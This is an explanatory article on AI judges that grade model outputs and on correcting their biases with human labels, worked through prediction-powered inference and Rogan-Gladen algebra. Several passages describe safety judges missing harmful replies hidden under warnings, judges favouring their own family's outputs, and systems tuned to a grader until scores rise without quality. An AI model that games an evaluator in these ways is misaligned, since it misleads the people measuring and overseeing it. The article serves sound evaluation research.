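# AI-judge errors that depend on what is being measured, and what correction with human labels can and cannot repair

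## How AI judges are used and how human labels correct them

An AI judge is a language model that grades or compares the outputs of AI models. Developers and researchers use AI judges because open-ended outputs, such as essays or medical advice, have no answer key, and people who can grade them well are slow and expensive. The standard way to correct for a judge's mistakes is to have people grade a small share of the same outputs and use those grades to adjust the judge's average score. How well this works depends on the kind of mistake. Some mistakes are close to random, while others depend on what is being measured, which may be the model that wrote the answer, the difficulty of the question, or the harmfulness of the output. The problem gets worse when someone selects or trains a model to score well with the judge, because this favours outputs that the judge overrates.

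### What an AI judge does

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways of setting up a judge. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. In single-answer grading, the judge scores one answer at a time. These scores can miss small differences between answers and can shift when the evaluator changes the judge model. In reference-guided grading, the judge also reads a correct solution, which helps with mathematics.

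Safety tests also use AI judges. The evaluator sends a model prompts that invite dangerous behaviour, and the judge decides whether each reply is safe. In July 2026 Anthropic called its model Claude Opus 5 its most aligned to date on an automated behavioral audit, where it had outscored three of the company's other models. According to an unofficial summary, *Automated Behavioral Audit*, the audit ran 2,300 simulated sessions per model, and a separate judge model scored behaviour on roughly 30 dimensions. Judges also supply rewards for training, which are the numbers that a training procedure pushes a model to increase.

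Evaluators use AI judges mostly because they are cheaper than human graders. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, found that a judge with a single written rubric matched or beat non-expert human graders in several cases and used less than a thousandth of the time and money. The human comparison was a small pilot, with three graders on each of two benchmarks. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, public bodies from nine countries and the European Union call automated grading "increasingly central" to how organisations compare AI systems. They advise evaluators to check it against human judgements on a representative sample.

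AI judges' scores are used in two ways. Some users want a model's average score, meaning the share of its answers that are correct, safe, or better than a rival's. The judge's individual errors then matter only through their combined effect on that average. Other users need a score for each output, to keep the best of several answers, block an unsafe reply, or reward a model in training. Each error then matters for the output it affects. Human labels can correct the average at modest cost, but they do much less to correct individual scores.

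### Labels, residuals, bias and variance

A human label is the trusted grade that a person or a panel gives one output. Evaluators treat it as the truth by convention, but Dev and colleagues warn that human graders make errors too. In Zheng and colleagues' data, human experts agreed with one another on only 81% of comparisons, excluding ties. Correction can at most bring a judge into line with the people who did the labelling.

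The residual is the judge score minus the human label for one output. If pass is scored 1 and fail 0, the residual is +1 when the judge passes a bad answer, −1 when it fails a good one, and 0 when judge and human agree. Judge bias is the average residual over the outputs of one evaluated model. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) defines bias separately for each model because the same judge can overrate one model and underrate another.

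Bias is a consistent error in one direction. Variance measures how much an estimate would change if the evaluator repeated the evaluation with new samples of questions. A 95% confidence interval uses the variance to put a range around the estimate. If the estimate has no bias, ranges built this way contain the true value in about 95 out of 100 repetitions. Grading more outputs with the judge reduces the variance but not the bias, so a large evaluation with a biased judge produces a narrow interval around a wrong estimate.

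### Subtracting the average error

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimates the bias from a small labelled sample and subtracts it. The evaluator runs the judge on a large number N of outputs, has people label a random n of them, and computes:

PPI estimate = average judge score on the N outputs − average residual on the n labelled outputs

In symbols, with f for a judge score and y for a human label:

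θ̂ = (1/N) Σ fᵢ − (1/n) Σ (fⱼ − yⱼ)

The first sum runs over all the judged outputs and the second over the labelled sample.

Suppose that a judge grades 10,000 answers from one model and passes 70% of them. People label a random 200 of these answers, with this result:

| | Human label: good | Human label: bad |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 114 | 26 |
| Judge fails | 6 | 54 |

Each of the 26 wrong passes has a residual of +1, and each of the 6 wrong failures has a residual of −1, so the average residual is (26 − 6)/200 = +0.10. The corrected estimate is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60, or 60%.

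*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives the 95% interval as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 × √(variance of the residuals / n + variance of the judge scores / N). In the example, the residuals have a variance of 0.15 and the judge scores 0.21, so the interval is 60% ± 5.4 percentage points. The formula assumes that the n labelled outputs are separate from the N others; here the 200 labelled outputs are among the 10,000, but the overlap changes almost nothing. Using the 200 labels alone would give 60% ± 6.8, and using the raw judge scores alone would give 70% ± 0.9, which is the narrowest of the three intervals but excludes 60%. Nearly all the width of the prediction-powered interval comes from the 200 labels, so judging a further 100,000 answers would barely narrow it.

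The subtraction works because the average residual in a random sample equals the judge bias in expectation, whatever the judge's errors look like. If the evaluator had instead labelled only the easy answers, or answers from another model, the subtraction could remove the wrong amount.

The same 200 labels also support an older correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. It uses two rates. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, here 114 of 120, or 95%. Specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails, here 54 of 80, or 67.5%. With the judge's pass rate of 0.70, the estimated true pass rate is (0.70 + 0.675 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.675 − 1) = 0.60, the same as before. The danger is that evaluators may treat sensitivity and specificity as fixed properties of a judge,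 measuring them on one model's outputs and reusing them on another's.

In the table, the judge and humans agree on 168 of 200 answers, or 84%, but the judge also has a bias of ten points, which the agreement rate does not reveal. Many researchers would stop using human labels at that level of agreement. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes how researchers check a judge against a small human sample, report "substantial agreement", and then run their significance tests on the raw judge scores. In the paper's simulations, for many of the usual agreement measures on numeric scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is presumably because a consistent judge adds little scatter, so even a small difference in bias between two conditions can produce a significant result.

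### Where the two ideas came from

AI judging and its correction with human labels both took their present form in 2023. Zheng and colleagues coined the term "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model) and compared AI judges with 58 expert-level human labellers on 80 two-turn questions. GPT-4 agreed with the humans on 85% of comparisons without ties, slightly more often than the humans agreed with each other. GPT-4 also gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than humans did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher, though the data were too thin to establish that judges favour themselves. Separately, Angelopoulos and colleagues developed prediction-powered inference (PPI) for use across the sciences, with examples from proteomics, astronomy and ecology. They noted that for averages it is closely related to an established method in survey sampling. Researchers have been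 slow to combine AI judges with PPI. Arawjo reports that researchers he spoke to in software engineering and language processing seemed unaware of PPI, and that a full-text search for the phrase in the ACM's library of computing papers returned ten results.

A method very like PPI was used for grading text before there were AI judges. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) combined human judgements with cheap automatic metrics, using an estimator that Dorner and colleagues treat as equivalent to PPI for this purpose. The savings were small, 7 to 13% of the cost of human evaluation. One of the metrics, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference text. It tracked human ratings well across whole question-answering systems, but across the single answers of one system the correlation was only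 0.31. An evaluator could therefore correct the average of such a metric and still have little idea which answers were good. Similarly, subtracting 0.10 in the example above identifies none of the wrong passes among the 9,800 unlabelled answers.

### Noise, and errors that depend on what is measured

An error is noise if its size and direction are unrelated to the output or its author. Such noise largely cancels out when many scores on a ten-point scale are averaged. It cancels less well in pass/fail grades, because a mistake can only lower the grade of a good answer or raise the grade of a bad one. If a judge gets 10% of all grades wrong at random, a model with a true pass rate of 90% scores 82%, and one with a true pass rate of 80% scores 74%. The better model still ranks first, but the gap shrinks from ten percentage points to eight. The bias also differs between the models, at eight points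 for the first and six for the second, even though the judge is equally likely to misgrade any answer.

A systematic error shifts scores in one direction. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept a set of answers to questions about videos fixed and changed only the sample gradings in the judge's instructions. When most of the samples were acceptances, measured accuracy rose by 26.8 points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another. An equal skew toward rejections left the judge close to the human consensus. Comparisons between models would still hold if the inflation were the same for every model, but a judge's errors can depend on what is being measured in four ways.

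A judge's bias can differ from one model to another, which can put the models in the wrong order. The model in the worked example has a true score of 60% and a judge bias of +0.10. If a second model has a true score of 65% and a bias of +0.02, the judge scores them 70% and 67% and ranks the worse model first. This happens with real models too. Dorner and colleagues graded ten leading models on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, using Llama 3 70B's answers as the answer key. Llama 3 70B was right on 79% of the questions, and the resulting ranking differed greatly from the true one.

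Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers to ten mathematics questions, each in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 gradings, but in only 3 of 20 when it also had a reference solution. In one case, it accepted a wrong answer to a problem it could solve by itself. If judges pass wrong answers more often on hard questions like these, the average gap between judge scores and human labels, measured mostly on easy questions, will understate how much the judge inflates scores on a hard test.

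Suppose an AI judge checks 10,000 replies to dangerous requests for harmfulness, and 100 of them are harmful. The judge catches the 50 blatant ones but passes the other 50, which bury usable instructions under warnings. Its labels put the share of safe replies at 99.5%, while the true share is 99%. The bias is half a percentage point, yet the judge has missed half of the harmful replies. A random sample of 200 replies would contain, on average, one of the replies it missed.

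*Optimization.* Chaganty and colleagues describe a summarization contest whose entrants tuned their systems to ROUGE. The systems' summaries ended up with ROUGE scores indistinguishable from those of summaries written by people, but human ratings had hardly changed. The tuning changed the relation between score and quality, so residuals measured beforehand would have been out of date.

Four kinds of evidence bear on how far human labels repair such errors. Mathematical results hold for any judge, however inaccurate, as long as their assumptions are met, but they don't show how large the errors are in practice. Controlled experiments can measure this. Researchers hold the quality of an answer fixed while changing, for example, its apparent author, or they compare the judge with an independent check of correctness. These experiments can isolate a cause, but only for the judges tested, and judge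 models change within months. In tests of the correction methods on simulated data, the researcher sets the true value and can count how often an interval contains it. On real data, the closest substitute for the truth is a larger set of human labels. The outputs change in response to the judge only in experiments with selection and training, so these experiments give the direct evidence on whether a correction measured at the start still fits at the end.

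## What the mathematics guarantees when judge errors are systematic

PPI gives the right answer on average for any judge, including one that favours its own developer's models or passes every answer to a hard question. The proof is short. Write θ for the true average human label over a model's outputs, and E[ ] for the average of a quantity over many repetitions of the evaluation. Then:

E[PPI estimate] = E[average judge score on the N outputs] − E[average residual on the n labelled outputs]

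= E[f] − E[f − y]

= E[y] = θ

The second line holds because the labelled outputs are a random sample. The third line holds because the judge score f is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels.

The guarantee holds even if the residuals depend on the quality of the answer, the difficulty of the question and the author, because a random sample contains, on average, each kind of output in its proper proportion. Suppose 30% of the questions are hard, and the judge inflates scores by 20 points on hard questions and by 2 points on easy ones. The overall bias is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 2 = 7.4 points. The expected average residual in a random sample is also 7.4 points, even if the evaluator doesn't know which questions are hard. Chen and colleagues prove that for pass/fail grades this holds exactly at every sample size, so even 20 labels give an unbiased, though very noisy, estimate.

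An unbiased estimate can still be worse than ignoring the judge. Imagine a judge that always gives the opposite of the human label. If people would pass 60% of a model's answers, this judge passes 40%, the average residual is −0.20, and the subtraction restores 60%. But every residual is now either +1 or −1, and they vary so much that the PPI estimate has about four times the variance of an estimate from the human labels alone. A later version of PPI limits this damage with a tuning weight, λ:

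PPI estimate = average human label on the n outputs + λ × (average judge score on the N outputs − average judge score on the n outputs)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 leaves only the human labels. The two averages in the bracket have the same expectation, so the bracket is zero on average and the estimate is unbiased for any λ. Chen and colleagues note that this requires λ not to depend on the labels. In practice, evaluators estimate the best λ from the same labels, which introduces a small bias that shrinks as the labelled sample grows.

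Researchers have to use the human labels to correct the whole average, not only the outputs that people graded. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a simpler practice, in which researchers use human labels where they have them and automated labels everywhere else. In the earlier example of 10,000 answers, replacing 200 of the judge's grades would move the estimate only from 70% to about 69.8%.

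The guarantee also extends beyond averages. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove versions of it for medians and regression coefficients, and *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) proves one for regressions on labelled documents. An evaluator could use these to test whether a model's answers get worse as questions get harder. Without correction, a judge that errs more on hard questions would make the result misleading. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, uncorrected automated labels with 90% accuracy produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true regression coefficient only 40% of the time.

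### What the proof assumes

The proof allows any kind of judge error, but it assumes, among other things, that the human-labelled outputs are drawn at random from those whose average the evaluator wants to know. This assumption fails if people grade only the answers that users complained about, or only those on which two judges disagree. Outputs can have different probabilities of being labelled, however. Egami and colleagues require only that the evaluator know these probabilities and that none be zero.

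Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 replies look borderline, and the evaluator has people label 100 of these and 100 of the other 9,000. The average residual is 0.42 among the borderline replies and 0.02 among the rest. A plain average over the 200 labels gives 0.22, which is far too high. Weighting each labelled reply by the inverse of its probability of being chosen for labelling, so that a borderline reply counts 10 times and any other reply 90 times, gives the true bias of 0.06. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) applies this idea to questions that demographic groups answer differently. The procedure starts with a random batch of human labels, uses it to find which groups the LLM predicts worst, and then collects more labels from those groups.

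Weighting cannot help with outputs that have no chance of being selected for human labelling. An evaluator who never labels the replies that the judge calls clearly safe will learn nothing about the harmful ones among them. Egami and colleagues also note that their condition rules out cases where the target documents are not yet available when people do the labelling. By this standard, labels from this month's version of a model do not justify correcting the judge's scores for next month's version.

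PPI also assumes that the human label measures what the evaluator cares about. If human graders and the judge both pass polished wrong answers, the residual on those answers is zero, and the correction leaves the error in place. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated this problem by correcting an automated classifier with the majority label of two human coders who tended to err on the same hard items. In the hardest of three settings, the 95% intervals for the average contained the true value only 43% of the time, even though the mean estimate over 1,000 runs was within one percentage point of it. Presumably the coders erred in different directions in different runs, so their errors cancelled across runs but not within one. For a regression coefficient with a true value of 1, the estimates were too low by at least 0.4 in every setting,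 and the intervals never contained the true value.

A majority vote doesn't help much here, because both coders are wrong about the same items. Chew and Williams instead have an expert re-grade a random part of the human-labelled sample, chosen with known probabilities, and use the expert's grades to correct the coders' labels just as the coders' labels correct the classifier's. This brought coverage back to around 95%. Any bias in the expert's grades still biases the final estimate.

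The labels must also not be used to choose the judge or the model whose scores they correct. Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the prediction rule, here the judge, is independent of the data. An evaluator violates this assumption by rewording the instructions until the judge agrees with 200 human labels, and then using the same labels to measure the judge's bias. In the extreme case, the evaluator pastes the labelled answers and their grades into the judge's prompt. The judge can then copy the grades, so every residual is zero and PPI subtracts nothing, though the judge may be just as wrong about the other answers. Egami and colleagues train a predictive model on the human labels, and they avoid a similar problem with cross-fitting. They split the data into groups and predict the labels in each group with a model trained only on the others. A related bias appears when an evaluator corrects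 the scores of twenty models and reports the highest, because part of the top model's lead is probably due to a lucky sample.

### Two models with different biases

The remaining assumption is that the labelled outputs and the judged outputs come from the same model. Evaluators comparing several models may be tempted to ignore it, because one set of labels is cheaper than a set for each model.

Suppose model A, the overrated model from the earlier example, comes from the same family as the judge. Its true score is 60%, and its judge score is 70%. Model B comes from another developer. People would pass 65% of its answers, and the judge passes 62%. A is eight points ahead of B on the raw judge scores, but its true score is five points lower than B's.

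If people label a random sample of each model's answers, the average residual will be about +0.10 for A and −0.03 for B. Subtracting each model's own residual gives 60% for A and 65% for B, which is the correct order. If the evaluator instead pools equal numbers of labels from both models and subtracts the overall average residual, 0.035, from both scores, the results are 66.5% for A and 58.5% for B. A still leads by eight points, because subtracting the same number from both scores doesn't change the gap between them. The proof still holds for the average of the two pooled estimates, 62.5%, which is the true average across both models' answers. But the pooled correction doesn't help the evaluator compare the models.

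Separate corrections give the right order in expectation, but a single evaluation can still get it wrong. Suppose that people label 200 answers from each model, and that they disagree with the judge on 18% of A's answers and 17% of B's. For pass/fail grades, the variance of the residuals is the disagreement rate minus the square of the bias, or 0.170 for A and 0.169 for B. If the judge has graded 10,000 answers from each model, the standard error of the corrected difference is:

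√(0.170/200 + 0.169/200 + 0.21/10,000 + 0.24/10,000) ≈ 0.042

The 95% interval therefore extends about eight points on either side of the estimate, and the true gap is only five points. In roughly one evaluation out of nine, the corrected scores will put the models in the wrong order. The evaluator would need about 1,200 labels per model to have an 80% chance of an interval that excludes zero. The judge also saves little effort here. The same 400 labels without any judge would give a standard error of 0.048, and there is a mathematical bound on how much any correction could improve on that. *Large Language Model Hacking* makes the similar point that corrections of this type reduce the risk of false findings but do not explicitly control the risk of missing real ones.

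The calculation treats the two labelled samples as independent. If both models answer the same questions and people label both answers to each question, the standard error may be smaller, because positively correlated residuals partly cancel in the difference.

### Correcting with sensitivity and specificity

The Rogan-Gladen correction seems to offer a way to avoid labelling every model's outputs. It starts from the judge's pass rate, p, which counts both the good answers it rightly passes and the bad ones it wrongly passes. If θ is the true share of good answers, then:

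p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity) = J × θ + (1 − specificity)

Here J is Youden's J, or sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. If the error rates are the same for two models, J is also the fraction of the true gap between them that appears in the judge's scores, so a judge with a J of 0.5 shows a ten-point gap as five points. Solving for θ gives the correction:

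θ = (p + specificity − 1) / J

If sensitivity and specificity were the same for every model, an evaluator could measure them once and reuse them indefinitely. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the method partly because it can survive a change in the share of good answers, which PPI with old labels does not. The reason is that constant error rates do not imply a constant bias. From the formula for p, the judge bias is:

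p − θ = (1 − specificity) − (1 − J) × θ

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. By this formula, the judge overrates a model by 20 points if 25% of its answers are good, by 10 points if 50% are, and not at all if 75% are. Suppose people labelled answers from an old version, of which 25% were good, and 50% of the new version's answers are good. The judge passes 60% of the new answers. PPI with the old labels subtracts 20 points and gives 40%. Rogan-Gladen gives (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/0.60 = 50%, which is correct. The simulation kept the true share of good answers at 50% in the test data and varied it from 25% to 75% in the labelled data. PPI was biased whenever the two shares differed, while Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased throughout.

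This is a real advantage, but it depends on the assumption that the judge's verdict depends only on whether the answer is good. Self-preference, a judge's tendency to score its own or its family's outputs above equally good outputs of other models, violates the assumption directly. In the example of models A and B, the biases and disagreement rates imply that the judge wrongly passes 14% of A's answers and wrongly fails 4%. For B it wrongly passes 7% and wrongly fails 10%. The error rates are therefore:

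| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 93% | 65% | 0.58 |
| Model B | 85% | 80% | 0.65 |

If the evaluator labels only B's answers and uses B's error rates for both models, the estimate for A is (0.70 + 0.80 − 1)/0.646, or 77%. A's true share is 60% and its raw judge score was 70%, so the correction makes the estimate worse. A now appears to lead B by 12 points.

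Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the size of this error for large samples:

error for A = [θ of A × (sensitivity on A − sensitivity on B) − (1 − θ of A) × (specificity on A − specificity on B)] / J on B

If a judge is better at grading one model than another, both of its error rates are lower for that model, and the two terms partly cancel. Self-preference raises sensitivity but lowers specificity, so the terms add. In the example, they contribute 5.2 and 6.0 points, and dividing the total of 11.2 by 0.646 gives 17.4 points.

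In practice, a judge's error rates seem to vary with the models being judged. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini predict which of two answers people would prefer, where one answer always came from Claude Opus 4. GPT-4o-mini identified 74% of Claude's losses to Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 44% of its losses to Qwen3-235B (this share is the judge's specificity). Each figure is based on about 50 labelled comparisons, so some of the difference is noise. Fiedler found that one judge passed 99% of Qwen 2.5's correct solutions to biology questions but only 75% of Gemma 3's.

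Lee and colleagues acknowledge that features such as an answer's length can influence the judge. They suggest estimating error rates separately for short and long answers, for example, then correcting each group and averaging the results. This should work for features that the evaluator can observe and has labels for. But when the relevant feature is which model wrote the answer, the evaluator has to label each model's outputs separately, which is the expense the method was supposed to avoid.

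An evaluator who has labels for each model has little reason to prefer Rogan-Gladen to PPI. Chen and colleagues prove that Rogan-Gladen has a higher variance than PPI in large samples for every imperfect judge that does better than chance. It is also biased in small samples, because it divides by an estimate of J. Lee and colleagues' approximation gives a bias of about five points for a model with a true score of 90%, if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 60% and the evaluator has 100 labelled good answers and 100 labelled bad ones. The bias is usually negligible with a better judge.

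### Why sharing labels turns PPI into Rogan-Gladen

An evaluator might hope to get around these problems by using PPI with another model's labels and choosing λ to suit. Fiedler shows that this leads straight back to Rogan-Gladen. Suppose that the labels come from model B and the evaluator wants to score model A. The natural estimate is:

estimate for A = average human label on B + λ × (average judge score on A − average judge score on B)

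With a model's own labels, the bracket is zero on average and any λ will do. Here the bracket estimates a real difference between two models, so λ has to take one particular value. Assume, as Rogan-Gladen does, that the judge's error rates are the same for both models. Since p = J × θ + (1 − specificity), the judge scores then differ by J × (θ of A − θ of B). The estimate is therefore unbiased only if:

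θ of B + λ × J × (θ of A − θ of B) = θ of A

This requires λ = 1/J. Substituting this value, with J and specificity estimated from B's labels, reproduces the Rogan-Gladen formula exactly. In the example, 0.65 + (0.70 − 0.62)/0.646 gives 77% again.

The same algebra shows that shared calibration, which uses one model's error rates to correct another's scores, can never reverse a wrong ranking. Subtracting one corrected score from the other cancels the specificity terms and leaves the raw gap divided by J. For any judge better than chance, J lies between 0 and 1, so the corrected gap is larger than the raw gap and has the same sign. Fiedler argues that this applies to every method that recovers a true difference from judge scores with shared error rates, because a poor judge shrinks the difference and the only remedy is to scale it back up.

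A weak judge therefore has opposite effects on λ in the two designs. When a model has its own human labels, the λ that minimises variance falls towards zero as J does, and PPI relies increasingly on those labels alone. For example, if J is 0.1 and the judge's pass rate and the true share of good answers are both 50% for that model, the best λ is about 0.1 with a large number of judged outputs. Under shared calibration, λ has to be 10, which multiplies any mismatch in error rates and the noise in the judge scores by ten.

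Fiedler proposes that evaluators check whether J differs between models before they share calibration, but cautions that finding no difference is not enough to justify sharing. J is a sum of sensitivity and specificity, so a rise in one can offset a fall in the other, as happens with self-preference. In the example, J differs by only 0.06 between A and B, and with 200 labels per model the standard error of that difference is about 0.08. The check would probably not detect a difference, even though the estimate is 17 points off. Comparing the average residuals works much better, since they differ by 13 points, or about three standard errors. But either check requires labels for both models, and an evaluator who has those can correct each model separately.

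## How systematic errors reduce the value of the judge

If an evaluator has to label some of every model's outputs anyway, the judge is useful only for reducing how many labels are needed. The label-saving factor, τ, is the number of human labels needed without the judge divided by the number needed with it, for the same precision. If τ is 2, then 200 labels plus a judge give the same precision as 400 labels without one. Dorner and colleagues show that τ depends on how closely judge scores and human labels correlate, and that it cannot exceed 2 when the judge agrees with people no more often than the evaluated model succeeds.

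### The variance of a corrected average

With judge scores f and human labels y, the tuned PPI estimate from n labelled outputs and N others has this variance:

Variance = Var(y)/n + λ² Var(f)/N + λ² Var(f)/n − 2λ Cov(f, y)/n

The first term is the variance of the human labels alone, and the next two are noise from the judge scores. The last term reduces the variance if judge scores and human labels tend to rise and fall together. If the labelled sample happens to contain unusually good answers, people and the judge will then both give it a high average. Comparing the judge's average on that sample with its average on the N other outputs shows that the sample is unusually good, and the formula adjusts for this.

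Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best weight:

λ* = Cov(f, y) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(f)]

If N is much larger than n, this is the slope of the straight line that best predicts human labels from judge scores. Substituting it into the variance gives:

Minimum variance = [Var(y)/n] × [1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)]

Here ρ is the correlation between judge score and human label. The label-saving factor is the variance of the labels alone divided by this minimum:

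τ = 1 / [1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)] ≤ 1/(1 − ρ²)

Judging more outputs brings τ closer to the ceiling on the right but never above it. ρ² is the share of the variation in human labels that a straight-line prediction from judge scores explains, and only human labels can measure the rest. Halving the number of labels therefore requires a correlation of at least 0.71, and cutting it to a tenth requires at least 0.95. ROUGE's correlation of 0.31 with human ratings of single answers would give a τ of 1.11, or a saving of about 10%, which fits the 7 to 13% that Chaganty and colleagues found.

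In the first worked example, ρ² is 0.45, the best λ is 0.70 and τ is about 1.8. Tuning narrows the 95% interval from ±5.4 points to ±5.1.

The saving is similar when comparing models A and B. To tell them apart equally reliably, the evaluator needs 1,200 labels per model with the original PPI, about 940 with tuned weights, and about 1,470 without the judge. If both models answer the same questions, choosing the two weights jointly can further reduce the variance of the estimated difference. But Dorner and colleagues warn that a model may then have a different estimated score in each comparison, so the comparisons may not produce a consistent ranking.

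### Why high agreement can go with a small saving

For pass/fail grades, the covariance is θ(1 − θ) × J, where θ is the true score and J is Youden's J. With p for the judge's pass rate, this gives:

ρ² = J² × θ(1 − θ) / [p(1 − p)]

Suppose a model's true score is 90%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 45%. Out of 1,000 answers:

| | Human label: good | Human label: bad |
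|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 855 | 55 |
| Judge fails | 45 | 45 |

The judge does well on the usual checks: it agrees with people on 900 answers, or 90%, and it passes 91% of the answers, so its bias is only one point. But J is 0.40, ρ² is about 0.18 and τ is about 1.2, so 200 human labels with the judge give about the same precision as 240 without it. Half of the answers that the judge fails are good, and it passes more than half of the bad ones. The original PPI, with λ fixed at 1, would be less precise than using the human labels alone, because the residuals have a variance of 0.100 and the human labels only 0.090.

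Agreement is high here mainly because 90% of the answers are good and the judge passes nearly all of those. Correlation depends on whether the judge can tell good answers from bad ones, so it also matters where the errors fall. The three judges below all agree with people on 90% of the same model's answers:

| Where the judge errs | Sensitivity | Specificity | Judge bias | ρ² | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
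| Equally often on good and bad answers | 90% | 90% | −8 points | 0.39 | 1.6 |
| More often on bad answers | 95% | 45% | +1 point | 0.18 | 1.2 |
| Only on good answers | 89% | 100% | −10 points | 0.44 | 1.8 |

The judge with the largest bias saves the most labels, and the one with the smallest bias saves the fewest. PPI can subtract a bias, but it can't recover distinctions the judge failed to make. A judge that accepts plausible wrong answers, as GPT-4 did with mathematics in Zheng and colleagues' test, will tend to resemble the judge in the second row.

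Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge with an agreement rate of r can still overestimate or underestimate a model's score by up to 1 − r, since all the disagreements may go the same way. At 90% agreement, the judge could misrank two models whose true scores differ by almost 20 points. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so an evaluator who relied on agreement alone would need more than 99% agreement for every model to be sure of ranking them correctly.

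High agreement also doesn't guarantee any saving in labels, even when the judge has no bias. If a model's true score is 99% and a judge passes a random 99% of its answers without reading them, the judge agrees with people about 98% of the time and has zero bias, but the correlation is zero and τ is 1. The evaluator can't make use of the lack of bias, because confirming it takes as many labels as measuring the score directly.

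Low agreement can be harmless if the errors are random. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that gave the right answer to 60% of the questions in MMLU and a random wrong answer to the rest. This judge ranked the models almost perfectly.

Youden's J is more informative than agreement. The same paper uses an equivalent measure, the average of sensitivity and specificity, and its bounds translate to:

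4θ(1 − θ)J² ≤ ρ² ≤ |J|

A judge with a J of 0.40 on a model's outputs can therefore never have a τ above 1.67 for that model. In the paper's tests on MMLU, the savings were much closer to the lower bound than the upper.

### When the judge is weaker than the model

The worst case for an AI judge is a new model that is better than the judge. Suppose that every question has two possible answers and the judge grades a model by comparing the model's answers with its own. The judge is right on 70% of the questions. Models C and D are both right on all of those. Model C is also right on another 10% of the questions, for a true score of 80%, and Model D on another 20%, for a true score of 90%.

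When the judge and a model are both wrong, they have picked the same wrong answer, so the judge marks it correct. This happens on 20% of the questions for C and 10% for D, so the judge gives C a score of 90% and D a score of 80%. In this example, the judge score of any model that is right wherever the judge is right equals 170% minus its true score, so the judge ranks such models in exactly the reverse order. Dorner and colleagues cite earlier findings that better classifiers tend to be right on most of the questions that weaker ones get right. They also built two fictitious models by correcting some of Claude Sonnet's wrong answers on MMLU. Judging the real and fictitious models by GPT-4's answers, which were 84% accurate, gave a badly distorted ranking.

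PPI with labels for both models would put C and D back in the right order. But ρ² is only about 0.03 for each, so the judge would reduce the number of labels needed by only about 3%. For two-answer questions, τ cannot exceed 1.125 if the judge is more than 50% accurate and the models are strictly better than the judge.

For pass/fail grades, a more sophisticated correction would not help much. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method has a lower variance than PPI with the best λ, given n outputs with both a judge score and a human label and N outputs with only a judge score. Their proof uses the Cramér-Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates. Chen and colleagues reach a matching result for large samples with a different proof. The theorem does not cover methods that also use information about the question, such as its subject. With graded scores,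 a straight line may predict the human label poorly, and in one of Chen and colleagues' simulations, fitting a curve gave narrower intervals.

The main theorem in Dorner and colleagues' paper shows that if a judge's agreement with people is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's true score, ρ² is at most 0.5, so τ is at most 2. For example, if a model's true score is 90%, people fail 10% of its answers. A judge that disagrees with people on 10% of the answers makes mistakes as often as the model does, so it is poor at counting the model's mistakes. The best such judge, shown in the last row of the table above, catches every bad answer and wrongly fails the same number of good ones, which gives a τ of 1.8. The best judge's τ rises towards 2 as the true score approaches 100%.

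The theorem's condition is natural when grading an answer is about as hard as producing it. On questions with two possible answers, the judge's agreement rate is its own accuracy, so the condition means that the judge is no more accurate than the model. The paper also shows that if a better judge errs ε times as often as the model, with ε no greater than 1, then τ is at most 2/ε. Cutting the number of labels tenfold therefore requires a judge that errs at most a fifth as often as the model. If the model's true score is 90%, the judge can disagree with people on at most 2% of answers. If the model gives safe replies 99% of the time, the judge can disagree on at most one reply in 500.

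Instead of a pass or a fail, judges can also give a probability that an answer is good. For these scores, Dorner and colleagues first recalibrate the judge so that, for example, people pass 80% of the answers it scores at 80%. They then replace the agreement rate with the average probability that the recalibrated judge gives to the human verdict. If this average is no higher than the model's true score, PPI again reduces the number of human labels needed by at most half. The result applies only to PPI, so some other method might do better.

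### Savings measured on real models

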